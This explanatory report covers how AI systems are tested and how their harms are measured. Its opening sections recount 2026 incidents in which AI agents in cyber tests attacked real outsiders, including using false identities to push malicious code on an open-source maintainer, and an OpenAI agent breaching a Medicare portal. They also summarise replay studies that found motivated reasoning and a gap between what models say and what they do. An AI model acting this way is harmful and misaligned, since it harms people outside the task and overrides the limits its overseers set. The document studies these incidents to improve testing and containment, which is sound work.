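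Requiring consent protects people but can distort a test's results. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 20% of applicants with career gaps, who make up a fifth of the total, and 5% of everyone else. The overall error rate is 8%. If only 40% of applicants with career gaps agree to the test, because they expect a machine to treat them badly, while 80% of the others agree, the test will show an error rate of 6.7%. Testers can correct for this by reporting the groups separately, but only if they know who refused.

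Britain's medicines regulator has run a sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock, since 2024. The five products in its first round included software that drafts the concluding section of a radiology report and a tool that answers clinicians' questions from official guidelines. The companies and the regulator used these products to work out how to detect invented statements, how much explanation a clinician needs, and how to monitor a product after it goes on sale. Taking part did not count as approval, so the regulator's published reports are more useful as evidence about how to test medical AI than as evidence that these products are safe.

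### A test that reached outsiders

Consent and reversal protect the people a tester knows about, but the cyber test that led AISI to pause its riskiest evaluations in July 2026 reached people who had nothing to do with it.

AISI tested seven models on two simulated computer networks in 122 runs. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

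In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to complete its task by getting malicious code into a real open-source software project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI learned of this when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour. The behaviour had continued for three days, since 25 July, because nothing was monitoring the agents as they worked.

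Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). It would be wrong to treat this as the model's usual rate. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. In some runs, a mistake in the agent's instructions also led it to believe that it couldn't solve the task by the intended route. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct. AISI thought models trained to behave well didn't need to be told to leave outsiders alone, so it gave the agents no such instruction.

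### What the replays found

An obvious defence of Mythos 5 is that it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, as its written reasoning often stated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* by replaying the run from just before the attack, with another AI system imitating the internet. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The AISI researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

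With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. So a mistaken belief can't fully explain the attack. Five of the six other models in this part of the study showed the same gap between their answers and their actions to some degree. A regulator should therefore be cautious about safety tests that consist of asking a model what it would do.

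Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons favoured carrying on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training has favoured finishing the task. However, they had no access to the training data, and their evidence for the cause is indirect.

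The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rates for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% or less, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did so.

Some of the low figures are more reassuring than others. When GPT-5.5 gave up on an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might go further where the obstacles were smaller. The newer Anthropic models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, and the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is due to that. The figure for GPT-6 Astra may overstate how often it would attack in reality, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tools' results were fabricated and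 may therefore have attacked more freely.

### Containing the next test

AISI made the mistake of leaving internet access open on purpose, but other testers have done so by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four used test environments from the same partner, which had told the models they were in a simulation without access to the internet. A configuration error had connected the environments to it. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 records of earlier tests, but that search missed a set of records containing the fourth. It then searched 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Testers evidently need to check the connection itself, because neither the model nor the people running the test could be relied on to know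 that it was live.

Explicit instructions reduce unsanctioned actions but do not prevent all of them. Such actions occurred in about 8% of AISI's runs, so 1,000 similar runs might include about 80 with one. If an explicit ban prevented 88% of them, as it did in the replays, about 10 would remain. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian government, warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting permissions, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. AISI (2026) now also holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

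Some security specialists oppose cutting tests off from the internet entirely. Dan Lahav, head of the AI security company Irregular, told Insurance Journal (*AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks*, 2026) that testers need to get as close as possible to the real threat. The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) notes that the timing of this argument is awkward because models from at least three companies had just breached real organisations during tests.

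The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because tests rarely need full internet access. AISI had connected agents to the internet partly so that they could download tools. A list of permitted sites would not have been enough, because GitHub, where the attack took place, is also a common source of tools. But read-only access to those sites would have let agents download the tools without letting them post the malicious code. If agents must be able to change a service, testers can build a copy of it or have another model imitate it, as OpenAI did.

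This arrangement can't measure how well a model deceives real strangers, who haven't consented to such an experiment. A tester could instead recruit volunteers to play the maintainers. The volunteers would be more suspicious than usual, so the result would probably understate the danger, but the test wouldn't harm anyone outside it. AISI had resumed most of its testing by October 2026, and it now has to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

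## Amsterdam's trial of a welfare screening algorithm

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed a program called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city assessed the program's likely effects, tested it on earlier applications and tried to remove a bias the test revealed. When the city then used the program on live cases, a different bias appeared, and the city abandoned the project.

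Outsiders can follow the whole sequence because the city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and city staff ran them and sent back the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it knows of no earlier arrangement like this. Independent evaluations of public AI systems in use are still rare, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency.

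### Assessments and an objection

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Smart Check algorithm would replace the caseworker in choosing which applications to investigate. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, find real problems in a larger share of them, and reduce bias. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

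The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam completed a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment and IAMA, the discussion-based human rights assessment. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

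The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project, after three meetings with city staff. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so it was disproportionate to process every applicant's data in this way. It also objected to the use of age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control. The developers continued with the project, but according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, they responded by removing variables that might discriminate, including age.

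The consultation therefore improved the model but did not affect the decision to build it. No choice of variables could have resolved the objection about proportionality, which is also IAMA's final question. Elected politicians had little chance to resolve it either, because the city council heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. Bagchi (2025), in *AVG Onderzoek*, reports that Amsterdam's audit office concluded in 2023 that using an algorithm like this is a political choice, and that the city's governing board had not made that choice.

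### How Smart Check scored applications

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each piece of information adds to a score. It used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. If an application scored above 0.56, the program marked it as worth investigating.

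The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. City staff had labelled which of these cases were worth investigating, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. A model trained on such labels can learn the prejudices of the people who assigned them. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026) gives the example of the Dutch student finance agency, whose staff picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students.

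Past investigations are also a poor sample of ordinary applications, because someone had usually already found these cases suspicious. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applications.

### Four measures of fairness

A model can be right or wrong to flag someone for investigation, and right or wrong not to flag them. Fairness measures compare these four outcomes between groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calculates four such measures for the city's first model.

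| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged / all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged / flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged / all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged / those who should not be investigated | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

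Non-Dutch applicants are treated worse on three of the four measures. The exception is the false discovery rate, which is higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant is more likely to be a mistake.

The measures conflict because a larger share of non-Dutch applications were judged worth investigating. The percentages imply about 597 in every 1,000, compared with 470 in every 1,000 Dutch applications. Per 1,000 applicants in each group, the model flagged 530 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly, and 346 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly. It wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants, but wrong flags were a smaller share of all flags in that group because it also correctly flagged many more people.

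Both proportions are far above the 7% that caseworkers usually flagged. Either these applications were unusually doubtful or the staff who labelled them had a looser standard for flagging, so the table is a better guide to the differences between groups than to how many ordinary applicants the model would flag.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. An unnecessary investigation can be stressful and delay money that people need, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that measure too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because a city has to check only the people it flags. For the false positive rate, it would also have to find out how many of the others had nothing to investigate.

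This choice is defensible, but it doesn't give equal protection to people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose the city had reduced the wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch level of 137 per 1,000. Only 403 of those 1,000 non-Dutch applicants should not be investigated, compared with 530 of the Dutch applicants. Their chances of a wrong flag would be:

137 / 403 = 34% for non-Dutch applicants

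137 / 530 = 26% for Dutch applicants

The model would now be fair by the city's measure, but an honest non-Dutch applicant would still be more likely than an honest Dutch one to be flagged for investigation.

When the groups really do differ, an imperfect model generally can't be equal on every measure of bias at once, but a more accurate model could narrow several of the gaps together. A perfect model would wrongly flag no one in either group, though it would still flag the groups at different rates. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem a little when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another.

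It is also uncertain whether the groups really differed. Weerts points out that one cannot tell from a dataset alone whether such a difference reflects real inequality or faulty labels. If one in ten of the model's "correct" flags on non-Dutch applicants counted as correct only because a caseworker made a mistake, their false discovery rate would rise from 33% to 40%, about the same as the Dutch rate. This was the only measure on which non-Dutch applicants did better.

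### A test without consequences

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

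The developers measured the caseworkers' mistakes in the same way, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, the city might have assumed that rejecting the model would leave it with a neutral process.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. In an invented example with two groups of equal size, staff have marked 60% of non-Western cases and 50% of Western cases as worth investigating, or 55% overall. A common method would count each marked non-Western case as 55/60, or 0.92 of a case, and each marked Western case as 55/50, or 1.1 cases, and would adjust the unmarked cases in the opposite direction. In the weighted data, both groups have the same 55% rate, so the model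 is less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of a problem.

After reweighting, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. The city's internal tests also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. The first model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the problem was worse in the new one. The city had not checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that the correction could leave hard-to-detect biases against smaller groups, such as migrant women.

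### The live pilot

Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot, though sources differ on the dates. Lighthouse Reports places the pilot between June and August 2023, openresearch.amsterdam between April and August, and *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, between April and July.

The sources also differ on the caseworkers' role. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process. Both may be partly true, since the Algorithm Register entry indicates that the model labelled every application and an employee then checked those it had flagged before any full investigation began. Because staff did not separately choose cases from the same applications, the city could not compare the model's selections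 with those its caseworkers would have made.

The model was meant to reduce investigations, but the number of investigations rose. Lighthouse Reports found that an investigation was about as likely to reveal a problem as before. The model's bias had also changed direction, and it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. If the two accounts use the same baseline, they can't both be right about false positives, because more investigations with an unchanged success rate must include more unnecessary ones. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight because the organisation published the totals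 behind its analysis. But without a comparison group, either result depends on which earlier period the analysts compared with the pilot.

The city's caution about bias is easier to defend. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, it would have wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women. The ratio of the two rates would be 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.92 to 1.61, so the true difference could be zero. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the ratio would be the same, but the interval would run from about 1.01 to 1.47 and just exclude a ratio of 1. A 22% gap is a good reason to investigate further, but with so few applications it may not prove that the model was biased against women.

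### Why it flagged too many people

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for live applications. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that half of the training cases were worth investigating and that a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case was one of them. The odds at the cut-off were then 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, compared with even odds for an average training case. If only 7% of live applications are worth investigating, the same evidence gives odds of:

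(0.07 / 0.93) × 1.27 = 0.096

That means the model would send people to investigators when there was only about a 9% chance that it should. To select only live applications with at least a 56% chance of warranting investigation, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

The calculation assumes that live and training cases differed only in how many were worth investigating. They probably differed in other ways too, and the 7% that caseworkers flagged may differ from the share that deserved it. But the city could have run the corrected model on new applications for a few weeks without investigating anyone, and the number of flags alone would have shown that the cut-off was too low.

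A higher cut-off would have led to fewer investigations, but it would not necessarily have removed the bias. Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have overcorrected when the model was used on ordinary applicants, who differed from the people in past investigations. Chance or a change in the mix of applicants since 2022 may also have played a part. Staff decided which flags were mistakes, so a change in their judgement could look like a change in the model.

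To separate these explanations, analysts would need to run both versions of the model on the same live applications and have people check the flagged applications without knowing which version had flagged them. Lighthouse Reports obtained totals for both versions, but the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the corrected model differed from the published ones by more than rounding could explain.

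### A failed system and a partly successful test

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but he accepted that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city council agreed to end the project the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

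Smart Check failed by the city's own standards, since it neither reduced investigations nor clearly treated people more fairly. The testing was more successful because it revealed one bias before the model affected anyone and led the city to stop the system after 1,600 applications, whereas the childcare benefits scandal went on for six years. But the pilot exposed people to unnecessary investigations, some of which a silent test could probably have prevented, and it ended before anyone understood what had gone wrong.

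The decision to stop seems right, mainly because the model had no clear benefit. Weerts explains that under Dutch law, an apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage needs an objective justification, meaning a legitimate aim and a proportionate way of achieving it. A city would struggle to justify a tool that finds problems no more reliably than its staff do. Bias alone would have been a weaker reason to stop, because the pilot's errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, whom caseworkers had also wrongly flagged more often.

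Most of this is missing from the national register's entry on Smart Check, which was last changed in September 2025 and lists the system as out of use. The entry still contains the city's pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics, selects cases better than staff, and leads to fewer unnecessary investigations. It gives no results from the pilot. Registration is voluntary, and Bagchi found that Amsterdam had listed 66 algorithms, the most of the ten largest Dutch municipalities, while Breda and Nijmegen had listed none. Amsterdam is therefore unusually open, but a register can still mislead readers if it keeps forecasts and omits results.

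The caseworkers have taken over again, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the city council from about mid-2024, describes a plan for a further pilot in which investigators would check some people at random as well as those who seem suspicious. Random checks would give the city a sample of cases that weren't chosen for looking suspicious, which Smart Check's developers lacked. But if the Participation Council's figure of 3% is right, 1,000 random checks on applications would find about 30 cases of fraud and subject about 970 other people to a check.

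## How harm is measured after release

Amsterdam could not tell whether Smart Check did more harm than the process it replaced, because it had no comparison group. To measure harm from reports of damage, an analyst needs a definition of the event, a count, a denominator (such as miles, patients or conversations), a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and a reason to attribute the difference to the system. Analysts come closest to having all five for driverless cars, because US regulators require crash reports and one operator, Waymo, publishes its mileage.

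### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do. Their starting point was the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, if cars had exactly that death rate, the chance of no deaths would fall to 5% after:

3.00 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

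"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the US rate for human drivers of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

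By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo still considers this too few miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and does not report those crashes separately.

The required distance also depends on what one counts. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted vehicles involved in fatal crashes in the cities where Waymo operated, excluding freeways. It counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the required distance would be about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. That is about half of Kalra and Paddock's figure, partly because a crash that kills one person often involves two or more vehicles, and counting each vehicle raises the rate.

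In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. An operator of self-driving vehicles knows only how often its own vehicles crash, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. Comparing it with the 1.9 would make the operator look far worse than it was.

### What counts as a crash

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required operators to report crashes if the automation was engaged in the 30 seconds before. At first this covered any physical contact, and one operator reported a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to tell the police about a crash only if it causes injury or damage above a threshold, and many don't report even those crashes. The threshold was $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona.

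Teoh and colleagues therefore had to find the driverless crashes that resembled the ones people report. They started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, and two that had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they read the operator's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver.

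Those 64 Waymo crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

The choice of definition affects this result much more than chance does. Counting all 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars in the sample would have given a rate of 7.4 per million and made Waymo seem 83% worse than human drivers. Counting only the 25 crashes the researchers were sure about would have made it seem 88% better. Their judgements were subjective, but including the "maybe" cases made Waymo look worse.

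NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, so a fall in reports after that date may not reflect a change in safety. For driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human, the agency also stopped requiring reports of some crashes in which the car had to be towed. Consumer Reports' *transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this and argued that NHTSA should have dealt with under-reporting instead. Crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag must still be reported, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, so counts of these crashes can be compared more reliably over time.

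### Operators that do not publish their mileage

US law does not require operators of driverless cars to report how far the cars drive. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes by Cruise's driverless cars that people might have reported to the police. Without full mileage figures, they could not say whether Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, crashed more often than its rival Waymo.

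*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing types of crash, which doesn't require mileage data. Crashes involving only one vehicle made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, between 19% and 56% of the human share depending on the definitions used. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. Human drivers hit the vehicle in front as often as they are hit from behind.

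This is useful evidence about how the cars crash, but it can't show how often they crash. A fleet could have a small share of single-vehicle crashes either because it avoids them or because it has so many crashes of other kinds.

Jang also found that towing is a poor measure of severity. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators collect any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

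Teoh and colleagues doubt that people can keep reading every crash report as fleets grow. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read the reports, and it was accurate on simple facts such as whether an airbag had opened. But it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of the 26 crashes where the recorded contact points showed that it was. Operators write the accounts, and the model's answers tended to follow their framing, so Jang used the contact points to identify the striking vehicle. NHTSA could make such work easier by requiring monthly mileage reports and standard codes for crash types, as Teoh and colleagues recommend.

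### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which shows 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. For injury crashes, the IIHS study found almost the same reduction, 81%, although the underlying rates are very different:

| Source | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
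| Teoh and colleagues, 2021 to 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's benchmark is higher partly because it includes an estimate of unreported injury crashes, about 32% of the total. It also gives more weight to the busier areas where Waymo's cars drive most. For its own cars' crashes, Waymo counts any alleged injury to anyone involved, while the IIHS study left out some minor complaints. The two sets of choices produced nearly the same ratio, which is good evidence that the ratio isn't a product of either set.

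The results for individual cities need more careful interpretation. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. But for injury crashes, the reductions were 76% in San Francisco and 81% in Phoenix. More than half of the human crashes in San Francisco's police data involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, so San Francisco's police probably record fewer minor crashes. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on two Waymo crashes.

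Critics object to using the average driver as the standard because that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA makes this objection in the headline of *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). Zipper (2026) argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we do not yet know. Waymo defends the average-driver standard by saying that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

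A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles compared Waymo with recent car models that have modern safety features. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, only slightly smaller reductions than against all cars. The insurer Swiss Re conducted the study with Waymo, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises it. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco as the comparison group, but Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles.

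The right comparison depends on the decision. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries should compare them with what passengers would otherwise use, such as an Uber, a bus or their own car. A regulator setting a standard for the software could reasonably require it to perform as well as a careful driver. The evidence that Waymo is safer than the average driver is now strong, at least for crashes with injuries on city streets, but it does not apply to other companies, freeways or snow.

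### Empty cars and slow streets

A lower injury rate could have causes other than better driving. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with occupied cars, Waymo's injury rate would have been roughly 40% higher, and the reduction in that rate would have been about 74% instead of 81%.

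So empty cars explain some, but not most, of the difference. Waymo also points out that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any airbag opens are down by 82% too.

Empty miles also add traffic. At the IIHS crash rates, total crashes would rise only if robotaxis drove more than about three miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. But if a passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a bus that was running anyway, the trip replaces no driving, and any crash is an extra one.

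The roads also differ. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Some of Waymo's advantage may come from using slower streets, but the researchers had no mileage by speed limit and could not adjust for this. On the other hand, a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark.

The IIHS and Waymo comparisons both count every crash, whoever was at fault. This makes sense because a car that brakes abruptly might cause many crashes in which the driver behind gets the blame. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones, although that difference could just about be due to chance.

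### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

An older example from medical AI shows the risk of relying on a developer's figures. Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, built a model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's accuracy score is the probability that it rates a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so guessing would score 0.5. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies with a total of 922,754 cases and found a score of 0.65.

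Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not tell from the developer's range, or even the pooled average, how well the alarm would work on its own wards.

Epic has since produced a second version, which researchers have tested on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports scores from 0.82 to 0.92, a large improvement. But the new version still raised many false alarms, and results still differed between institutions. The study recommends that each hospital check the model on its own patients and silence repeated alerts. Hospitals commonly install such tools without checking them themselves, so outside evaluation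 has improved faster than routine monitoring.

The false-alarm rate of a sepsis alarm depends on whether it is calculated per patient or per alarm. The per-alarm rate is closer to what nurses experience, because they answer each alarm. Suppose the alarm goes off for 40 patients with sepsis and 160 without it. Of the patients with an alarm, 20% have sepsis. But if the alarm sounds three times for each of the 40 and six times for each of the 160, only 120 of 1,080 alarms, or 11%, are for a patient with sepsis.

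Even a very accurate alarm may not help anyone, because doctors may already have noticed the patients it identifies. To measure benefit or harm, a hospital would have to compare deaths or delays in treatment with and without the alarm.

### Reporting duties for AI incidents

General-purpose models have no equivalent of the police crash report, and harm is harder to attribute to them. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 20 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis in an ordinary year. About 20,000 users would develop it that year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of them would have disturbing conversations on record. Those records might justify an investigation, but an analyst would need a comparison group to show that the chatbot had raised the rate.

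Lawmakers have started by requiring reports of individual events. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. These are failures that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The provider must report once it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. A separate article requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

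California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, covering theft of a model or loss of control over one, if somebody is hurt; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases such a risk.

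Incident reports work well for harms that someone can notice in a single case, but they are much worse at revealing harms that appear only in totals. In the earlier hiring example, about eight women lost a job offer because of a biased tool, but no individual rejection would have looked like an incident. Finding that kind of harm requires routinely collecting statistics on everyone the system affects.

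### OpenAI's disclosures in 2026

Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The best-documented case is a breach of an Australian government website, because ministers later gave parliament almost 100 pages of messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events.

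On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

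OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told the Australian government on 10 September, by emailing a public tip-off inbox. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI to*, reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long". Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable*, adds that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

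Neither the EU's Article 73 nor SB 53 seems to cover this breach. The agent was an internal research system, not a high-risk product on the EU market, and nobody was hurt. If a 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But the limit would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to record the breach. A deadline that starts on discovery gives a company no reason to look for breaches sooner, so a reporting duty works best if the company is also required to monitor its systems.

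### Why a rising count may be good news

An incident count depends on how many incidents happen and on how many of them somebody finds and reports. Suppose 100 incidents happen in one year and companies report 10% of them. The next year a new law takes effect, 80 incidents happen, and companies report 40% of them. The count rises from 10 to 32, although the number of incidents has fallen by a fifth.

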